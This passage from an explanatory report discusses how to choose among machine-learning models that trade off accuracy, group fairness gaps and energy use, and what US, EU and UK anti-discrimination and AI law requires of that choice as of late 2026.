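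A tolerance of five percentage points can also be too large. In one task, Rahman and colleagues predicted which Americans would make ten or more medical visits in a year. The ordinary network had an accuracy of 86.6%, so the rule accepted any model above 81.6%. On what seems to be the same survey data, predicting fewer than ten visits for everyone is about 83% accurate. One of the models they selected had an accuracy of 82.26%, which is probably no better than that.

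### Knee points and prices

A knee point is a place on the front where the terms of trade suddenly get worse. Robertson and colleagues mention knees among the features that developers can see only if they explore the whole front. On accuracy and gap alone, the front has four models, A, B, C and F:

| Move | Accuracy lost | Gap closed | Accuracy lost per point of gap closed | Change in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
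| A to B | 1 point | 5 points | 0.20 | −310 J |
| B to C | 2 points | 6 points | 0.33 | +60 J |
| C to F | 7 points | 6 points | 1.17 | −145 J |

The trade-off is more than three times as steep after C, so C is the knee. But C is the knee only because F, the constant predictor, is on the front. Once the developer discards F, C is the end of the front and B is the only model between the two ends.

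The accuracy lost per point of gap closed is a more useful guide than the knee. A developer who will give up at most half a point of accuracy to close one point of the gap moves from A to B, then to C, and stops. This limit is equivalent to minimizing a weighted sum with twice as much weight on error as on the gap, but it is in units that people can discuss. In a group of 500 women and 500 men, moving from B to C adds 20 wrong predictions and reduces the difference between the numbers of women and men with positive predictions from 60 to 30.

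The same calculation works for energy. Going from E to B adds five points of accuracy and 80 joules, or 16 joules per point. Going from B to A adds one more point and 310 joules, or about 30 milligrams of CO2-equivalent.

*Smart but Costly* (2025), a study of language models, rejects any constant exchange rate between energy and accuracy because the relationship between them can be nonlinear. Instead, it fits a curve of expected accuracy at each level of energy efficiency and penalizes models that fall below it. The jump from 16 to 310 joules per point supports the objection if the aim is to judge whether a model is efficient for its size, but it doesn't show that the value of a correct prediction changes. A curve fitted to the candidates also has the same problem as H, because it moves when the candidates change.

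### Votes and automatic weights

Some methods try to avoid weighting the measures against each other. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats accuracy, fairness and efficiency as voters who rank the models. It argues that averaging assumes a meaningful scale, which a measure such as interpretability may not have. Arrow's theorem, from voting theory, shows that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. The paper therefore looks for special cases where voting works, such as when the models can be ordered so that each measure has one best point and gets steadily worse on either side.

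Choosing among the six models by majority vote, with one vote each for accuracy, group gap and energy use, works poorly. Model F beats every other model by two votes to one because it has the smallest gap and the lowest energy use, even though it is the least accurate. Without F, model B beats every remaining model.

Formulas can also generate weights from the data. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026), which examines sets of almost equally good models, lets users set weights for two evaluation metrics themselves or calculate them with one of two formulas. One of these, CRITIC, gives more weight to the metric that varies more among the candidates. Applied to the unscaled accuracies and gaps of the six models, it gives accuracy a weight of 0.37 and the gap a weight of 0.63, and F again ranks first. However, a metric that varies a lot among the trials may not matter much to the people affected.

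### Asking people what they want

Robertson and colleagues built the method ManyFairHPO (2024) around human judgment. It has three stages:

1. A search optimizes a predictive score and several disparity measures together, without any weights.
2. People who know the application examine the front, see which measures conflict and assign a weight to each.
3. The program picks the model with the lowest weighted sum.

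The search uses NSGA-III, a variant of NSGA-II for larger numbers of measures. Robertson and colleagues used it to optimize F1 and four measures of disparity together, with 1,000 trials per search. For each pair of F1 and one disparity measure, the fronts were about as good as those from separate searches for that pair. Adding measures therefore did little to worsen the fronts, at least with this many trials.

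The method shows where disparity measures conflict by reporting how much hypervolume a search loses on one measure when it optimizes another. These conflicts varied a lot from dataset to dataset, so a developer can't look them up in advance.

The case study concerns law school admissions at a hypothetical university. The university wants to keep its academic standards, and its diversity committee wants to admit more students from under-represented groups. They start by giving F1 and the demographic parity gap between Black and white applicants weights of 0.5 each. The front then shows that a small parity gap conflicts with a measure of individual fairness, under which equally qualified applicants should get the same decision.

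Two models with similar error illustrate the conflict. One accepts 13% of Black applicants and has a parity gap of 18 percentage points, while the other accepts 8% and has a gap of 23 points. Robertson and colleagues worry about a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a school admits unqualified students, they struggle, and their results make later models less favorable to their group. The parties therefore change the weights to 0.5 on F1, 0.2 on the parity gap and 0.3 on individual fairness.

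The figures don't clearly support shifting weight away from parity. Of the five additional Black applicants per hundred whom the first model accepts, three are qualified and two are not, so a shift meant to avoid accepting unqualified applicants could also exclude qualified ones. The example shows how a front can inform a discussion, but a real committee might have drawn the opposite conclusion from it.

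The weighted sum in ManyFairHPO avoids the problem with H because F1 and the disparity measures already run from 0 to 1. Of the six models, C scores 0.115 and F scores 0.120 with equal weights on error and gap, and these scores don't change if the search finds other models. Energy has no natural upper limit, so a developer who adds it to the sum must choose a scale.

Rahman and colleagues also modeled parties with different aims, and took their preferences from the literature instead of interviews. For COMPAS, they assumed that public safety advocates want similar risk scores for people with similar criminal records who did reoffend, whatever their race. They assumed that civil rights organizations want similar average scores for the racial groups as a whole. Each measure is a ratio, with 1 meaning equal treatment:

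| Who sets the weights | Public safety measure | Civil rights measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety advocates alone | 0.83 | – | 94.25% |
| Civil rights organizations alone | – | 0.95 | 96.1% |
| Both, with equal weights | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.66% |

With equal weights, the public safety measure fell by 0.13 and the civil rights measure by 0.03. This may be partly because the joint run penalized disparity more overall than the public safety advocates' own run did. Even so, people who agree on equal weights should check how much each side loses. The accuracies are far too high for COMPAS, which again suggests leakage.

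Few studies have asked real people. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, gave 26 people without AI training the German Credit data and asked them which attributes to protect, how to measure fairness for each one and how much unfairness to tolerate. Their answers differed from common practice in several ways:

- They protected six attributes on average, including some that the law doesn't cover, such as whether an applicant had a telephone.
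- Twenty of them used different measures for different attributes.
- None chose demographic parity, the measure that many searches minimize.
- Their limits were strict, with an average of 3.2% for the equalized odds gap between foreign workers and others. Developers often accept about 10%.

Their most popular choice was counterfactual fairness, which the study defined as getting the same prediction when only the protected attribute changes. A developer can meet that definition by deleting that attribute's column, which may leave the gap between groups as wide as before. The strict limits are also hard to check on a dataset as small as German Credit.

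The study is small, and participants were not asked how much accuracy they would give up for a stricter limit. Ten of the 26 changed the order of their priorities during the session, and nine said the measures took considerable time and effort to understand. These results are a reason to show people concrete consequences before asking them for a number, but they don't justify ignoring what people want.

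People may find it easier to compare options than to set weights. *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning* (2023) describes a method that shows a user pairs of Pareto fronts, asks which is better and learns from the answers what the search should optimize. A developer can do the same with single models. Someone who prefers C to B is willing to lose a third of a point of accuracy for each point of gap closed. If the same person prefers C to F, the most they would lose per point of gap closed is below 1.17 points.

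### Should the three measures be added at all?

One objection to any weighted sum is that the three measures affect different people. In lending, a wrong prediction harms the applicant who is wrongly refused a loan, a group disparity harms members of one group, and emissions harm people everywhere. A weighted sum lets electricity savings offset a wrongly refused loan, although the refused applicant gets nothing in return. Edalatpanah describes decision methods based on this concern. In some, a very poor result on one criterion rules out an option, and some models of sustainability do not allow gains in one critical area to offset losses in another.

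The usual reply is that any choice implies weights, even if nobody writes them down. Whoever picks C over B has decided that narrowing the gap by six points is worth losing two points of accuracy and using 60 more joules. Thresholds also imply odd trade-offs. With a limit of 0.10, reducing the gap from 0.101 to 0.099 justifies almost any loss of accuracy above the floor, while a further reduction to 0.06 counts for nothing.

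The reply's arithmetic is correct, but a single choice is consistent with a range of trade-off rates between the objectives, and a lender may set a limit for a reason unrelated to those rates, such as a promise to applicants. Weights alone also don't settle much, because a developer can often find weights that justify a favorite. Shih and colleagues say that changing the weights can put any non-dominated option first, though this is slightly too strong for a weighted sum, which can miss good compromises.

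The most workable approach combines limits with explicit trade-off rates. The limits protect people from losses that a gain elsewhere shouldn't justify, and the rates are used to choose among the remaining models. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example in which most models on a bank's front would lose the bank money. Discarding those first leaves a few realistic options, so the parties can concentrate on the necessary sacrifices.

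Energy should be considered separately because its importance varies so much. For a lender with 10,000 applicants, choosing A over B prevents about 100 wrong predictions and adds 30 milligrams of CO2-equivalent in training. Equal weighting gives energy a third of the total weight even in this case, where no plausible carbon price would make it decisive.

Having more users doesn't necessarily change this. Training energy matters even less, and prediction energy and wrong predictions both rise in proportion to the number of users, so the balance between them stays the same. When Chattaraj and colleagues measured energy use on Adult, the support vector machine used about 26 millijoules more per prediction than the neural network. If the network were one percentage point less accurate than the support vector machine, using it would save about 2.6 joules, or a quarter of a milligram of CO2-equivalent,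 for each additional wrong prediction.

How much energy use matters depends mainly on the size of the model. Even a short search that fine-tunes a small language model emits tens of kilograms of carbon dioxide. At that scale, the developer should set a separate limit or price on energy before the search, when it can still reduce the number of trials.

### A procedure

These steps combine the rules that held up on the six models:

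1. **Discard models that are no better than a constant predictor.** This removes F. The comparison should use the same data and allow for chance, so a model with a tiny lead goes too.
2. **Choose the gap measure.** The choice should follow from the kind of decision, as Rodolfa and colleagues advise. Robertson and colleagues would wait until the front shows which measures conflict. A developer can do both by naming the main measure before the search and checking the others afterwards.
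3. **Set floors.** A minimum accuracy and a maximum gap should reflect what the model is for and any legal duties. If no model meets them, the developer can add versions of the most accurate model with different thresholds for each group, where the law allows it, before relaxing a limit.
4. **Pick the best remaining model at a stated price.** At half a point of accuracy per point of gap, this is C.
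5. **Treat near-ties as ties.** With 1,800 test people and models that disagree about one person in ten, differences of less than about 1.4 points in accuracy or 4 points in the gap could easily be chance. The developer should compare every candidate with the best one, since a chain of small differences can add up to a large one.
6. **Break ties by energy.** Suppose the search also found a small decision tree with an accuracy of 0.825, a gap of 0.065 and a training energy of 20 joules. It ties with C and uses 130 joules less, so the developer should take the tree. For a model that will make millions of predictions, the figure to compare is lifetime energy.
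7. **Record the reasons.** The record should give the limits and when the developer set them, the price, the runner-up and what the choice cost. If the developer takes C over B, the entry might be "20 more errors per 1,000 people, gap reduced from 12 points to 6, 60 joules disregarded". Someone who disagrees can then argue with the price.

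## What does the law ask of the choice?

No US, EU or UK law specifies which model on a Pareto front a developer must choose. But anti-discrimination law can make a company liable for using one model when another would have served it equally well with a smaller gap between groups. In the United States, that risk has shrunk for most loans since July 2026 but remains for mortgages and hiring. EU duties on accuracy and group disparities in credit, hiring and education systems start in December 2027. None of these rules limits the energy that a small tabular model uses.

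### The less discriminatory alternative

US law recognizes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason. In a disparate-impact case, the burden of proof moves back and forth:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice causes a disparity, such as a gap in loan approvals between women and men.
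2. The company shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
3. The plaintiff can still win by presenting an alternative that meets the same need with a smaller disparity.

A hyperparameter search can supply the alternative in step 3, because many models tie on accuracy but differ in their gaps. Suppose a lender uses model A from the six-model example, which has an accuracy of 0.86 and a demographic parity gap of 0.17. A plaintiff could point to model B, which has an accuracy of 0.85 and a gap of 0.12.

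US agencies have disagreed about how good an alternative has to be, and so about whether B counts. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reports that the housing department rejected a requirement that alternatives be equally effective. The standard in credit guidance has varied over time between "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" and merely serving the same purpose. In cases against the lending arms of Honda and Toyota, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed alternatives that would have cost the companies interest revenue.

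Under the strict version, B fails because it is one point less accurate. But on a test set the size of the COMPAS one, a one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, while a five-point difference in the gap probably isn't. A court could reasonably treat the two models as equally accurate.

Some lenders already search this way. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few practitioners described building thousands of candidate models and picking the one with the least disparity within 1% to 2% of the best performance. With a tolerance of two points, that rule would select B and exclude C, which is three points less accurate than A. Other firms searched far less thoroughly, and participants blamed the variation partly on regulators, who had never specified how to test.

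### Defining a less discriminatory algorithm

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas propose that an alternative to a predictive model qualifies as a less discriminatory algorithm if one can reasonably project that it will be at least as accurate and have a significantly smaller demographic parity gap. This is close to dominance on those two measures, so if a model is on the front for them, no other trial qualifies when judged by the same scores. A plaintiff may still find an alternative that the search missed.

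The word "project" matters because a model's scores on existing data don't establish how it will perform on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues show this with a rule that approves exactly the good borrowers in the lender's development data and everyone who applied later. The rule has perfect accuracy on the development data and no gap between groups among the later applicants, yet no lender could use it. Any plaintiff's model that has overfitted has a milder form of the same problem.

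Developers normally detect overfitting with held-out data, but a court may have none, because the plaintiff may have used all the available data to build the alternative. Testing the alternative on new applicants would show its approval rates at once, but repayment takes years to observe, and the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to apply a standard of reasonableness that considers how complex the alternative is. If a lender uses logistic regression because it has little data, a neural network with better scores on the same data may not do better on new applicants. Models from the same family are easier to compare. In a search across five families, the model with the best recorded scores may come from the family most prone to overfitting.

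Laufer and colleagues argue that judgments about past conduct should rest on the data available during development, while later data can help decide which model to use from now on. Suppose two models look equally good during development, the lender picks one at random, and data from later applicants show that the other has a smaller gap between groups. Judging that choice by the later data would make the lender liable for something it couldn't have known.

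A search leaves many rejected models that may look better in hindsight. In Laufer and colleagues' German Credit experiments, more than 98% of the searches passed over a model that had a smaller gap between groups on new data. They conclude that it may be a mistake to punish firms for having considered and rejected such models. A dated record of the scores and reasons behind a choice would help a lender make this argument.

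### Could a company claim that no alternative exists?

A company might argue that accuracy makes a gap unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues calculate when this is true. They define a model's utility as its true-positive rate minus λ times its false-positive rate, where λ is the relative cost of a false positive. If group 1 has the higher base rate, an alternative with no gap and at least the same utility exists whenever the original model's utility is no higher than

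U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λ × n₂/n₋) × (p₁ − p₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of truly positive and negative people, and p₁ and p₂ are the base rates. The two terms in the minimum are the losses from closing the gap by rejecting positive people in group 1 and by accepting negative people in group 2.

On Adult, about two thirds of people are men, and 24% of people are positive, with base rates of 0.31 for men and 0.11 for women. With λ = 1, the terms are 2.8 and 0.43, so U* = 1 − 0.43 × 0.20 = 0.91. A good but imperfect model with a true-positive rate of 0.65 and a false-positive rate of 0.07 has a utility of 0.58, so the mathematical limit is no defense for a realistic model. But the proof assumes that someone knows every true outcome, so it doesn't show that a learning algorithm could find the alternative.

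The company might instead argue that the search is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a less disparate model exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof relates it to deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to an exact total. However, given each person's true probability of a positive outcome, an efficient method can get as close to the smallest possible gap as the developer wants. If the law requires a significant improvement, a plaintiff's search is unlikely to threaten a company that gets close enough.

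Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) took a more direct approach for lending. As Laufer and colleagues describe it, their method uses mixed-integer programming to find a linear classifier with a smaller disparity while limiting both the false-positive and false-negative rates. This form of exact optimization can handle yes-or-no decisions and, unlike random search, can prove that no better linear model exists for a dataset. The proof would cover only linear models and that dataset, so the classifier might still perform worse on new applicants.

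*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses mortgage lending as its example and suggests widening the search by comparing families of models as well as tuning one family. The searches described in earlier sections already do this. None of this work settles how many trials make a search reasonable, although *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* offers a rule for when to stop.

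### US law in December 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). It tells federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to review pending cases that rely on them. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs kept the right to sue under laws that allow disparate-impact claims.

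The larger change for lenders came from the CFPB, which writes the regulation for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. For almost 50 years, the regulation said that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) deletes that language and states that the test does not apply under the Act. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026.

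The CFPB argues that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics but has no wording about effects, unlike the employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims. Opponents reply that the Court used the same phrase when it first recognized such claims in 1971, and that a 1976 Senate report told courts to follow that case. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims.

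Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* describes one by the National Fair Housing Alliance in Washington. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed the other on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The NCLC, a consumer advocacy organization, represents the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts case, so its account is not neutral, but it concedes that a disparate-impact claim under the Act would now need a court to reject the CFPB's reading.

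The position therefore depends on what the model decides:

| Decision | Federal law | Disparate-impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | Fair Housing Act | The Supreme Court upheld them in 2015. In January 2026, the housing department proposed repealing its own regulation on them. |
| Credit card, car loan or personal loan | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The CFPB rule denies them, and the lawsuits dispute the rule. |
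| Hiring | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Congress wrote the burdens of proof into the statute in 1991. |
| Services with federal funding, such as many hospitals and universities | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | The Supreme Court has held that the statute doesn't allow them, and the 2025 order began the repeal of regulations that did. |

State law may cover loans that federal law no longer covers. The NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may violate state law. The 2025 order directs the Attorney General to look for grounds on which federal law might override these state laws. For now, a lender that operates nationally has reason to search for a less disparate model.

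### Limits on group-specific thresholds

Even where the law encourages a smaller gap between groups, it may forbid the simplest way to get one, which is to set a different threshold for each group. Under the CFPB rule, age is the only protected characteristic that a credit scoring system may use as a variable, and it must not count against elderly applicants. A lower approval threshold for women would use sex to decide each application, which is disparate treatment. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

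Post-processing by group, which narrowed the equalized odds gap so easily in experiments, is therefore largely unavailable to US lenders and employers. The law is less clear on bias-mitigation methods such as reweighing, which use group membership only in training and produce a model that doesn't need to know an applicant's group. The rule still prohibits neutral-looking criteria that act as proxies for a protected characteristic if the lender intends them to favor or disadvantage a group. A lender that trained a model specifically to approve more people from one group might be accused of this.

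Choosing among ordinary trials is probably safer. In the experiments by Laufer and colleagues, the algorithms trained without instructions to reduce the gap, and the researchers used group membership only to compare the finished models. Lenders still need to know or estimate each person's group to make this comparison. Except for mortgages, they generally may not ask applicants their race, so they often infer it from names and addresses. Errors in these estimates make the measured gap noisier. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep using such estimates to check their models.

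### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by use, so a small decision tree can be "high-risk". High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants, decide on admission to education or estimate a person's risk of reoffending. The category covers most of the uses that this field's datasets stand in for, although predicting income isn't high-risk in itself. European Commission guidelines may exclude some uses of logistic regression from the Act, because they place certain long-established statistical methods outside the definition of AI.

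Developers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions for use. They must also examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups, or specify which gap to measure. Several models on the same front could meet these duties.

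These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the start date for uses such as credit, employment and education from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, which might include a hospital survival model, the start date is August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

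The amendment also makes disparities easier to measure. EU data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, which includes ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. Measuring a gap between ethnic groups therefore usually requires a special exception, unlike measuring a gap between women and men. Developers of high-risk AI systems already had an exception for detecting and correcting biases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends it to organizations that use those systems, and to other AI systems.

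The exception applies only when strictly necessary. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, developers of high-risk systems must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. In the 2024 search by Pagliari and colleagues, regressions linked the original data to wider gaps between groups than the synthetic data. A developer who measured disparity only on synthetic data could therefore underestimate it, which is an argument for using real data. The exception lets developers use the data to measure and correct bias, but it doesn't by itself make different thresholds for ethnic groups lawful.

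### UK bank guidance

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, has applied the model-risk principles in supervisory statement SS1/23 since May 2024. The principles cover banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Their definition of a model is broad enough to include a logistic regression that scores loan applicants.

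Banks have to rank their models by importance and complexity, justify each model's design and data, check the data for inappropriate biases, and have independent staff validate the model. The principles set no accuracy threshold and no limit on group disparity. A more complex model ranks higher and gets more scrutiny, so a bank has a practical reason to prefer a small decision tree to a neural network with similar scores.

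Limits on disparity come from the Equality Act 2010 instead. A practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Proportionality would be harder to prove if a model with similar accuracy and a smaller gap between groups were available. The Act also generally forbids treating an individual less favorably because of sex or race, so separate thresholds for each group are risky in the UK too.

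### Energy

The AI Act's main energy rule requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption. The rule doesn't apply to a model trained to predict loan defaults, and it probably doesn't apply to a pretrained tabular model such as TabPFN, which does only one kind of task. The Act also calls for technical standards on reducing the energy consumption of high-risk systems. These could cover a credit model, but following them would be voluntary.

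The US rules on discrimination and the UK principles set no energy requirement. Choosing a model for its low energy use could weaken a lender's defense in a disparate-impact case. If a lender chose model E for its low training energy, B, C and D could each serve as a less discriminatory alternative, because each is more accurate and has a smaller group disparity. The lender would have to argue that saving energy is a business need, but choosing E over B saves only 80 joules, worth about three millionths of a dollar at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.
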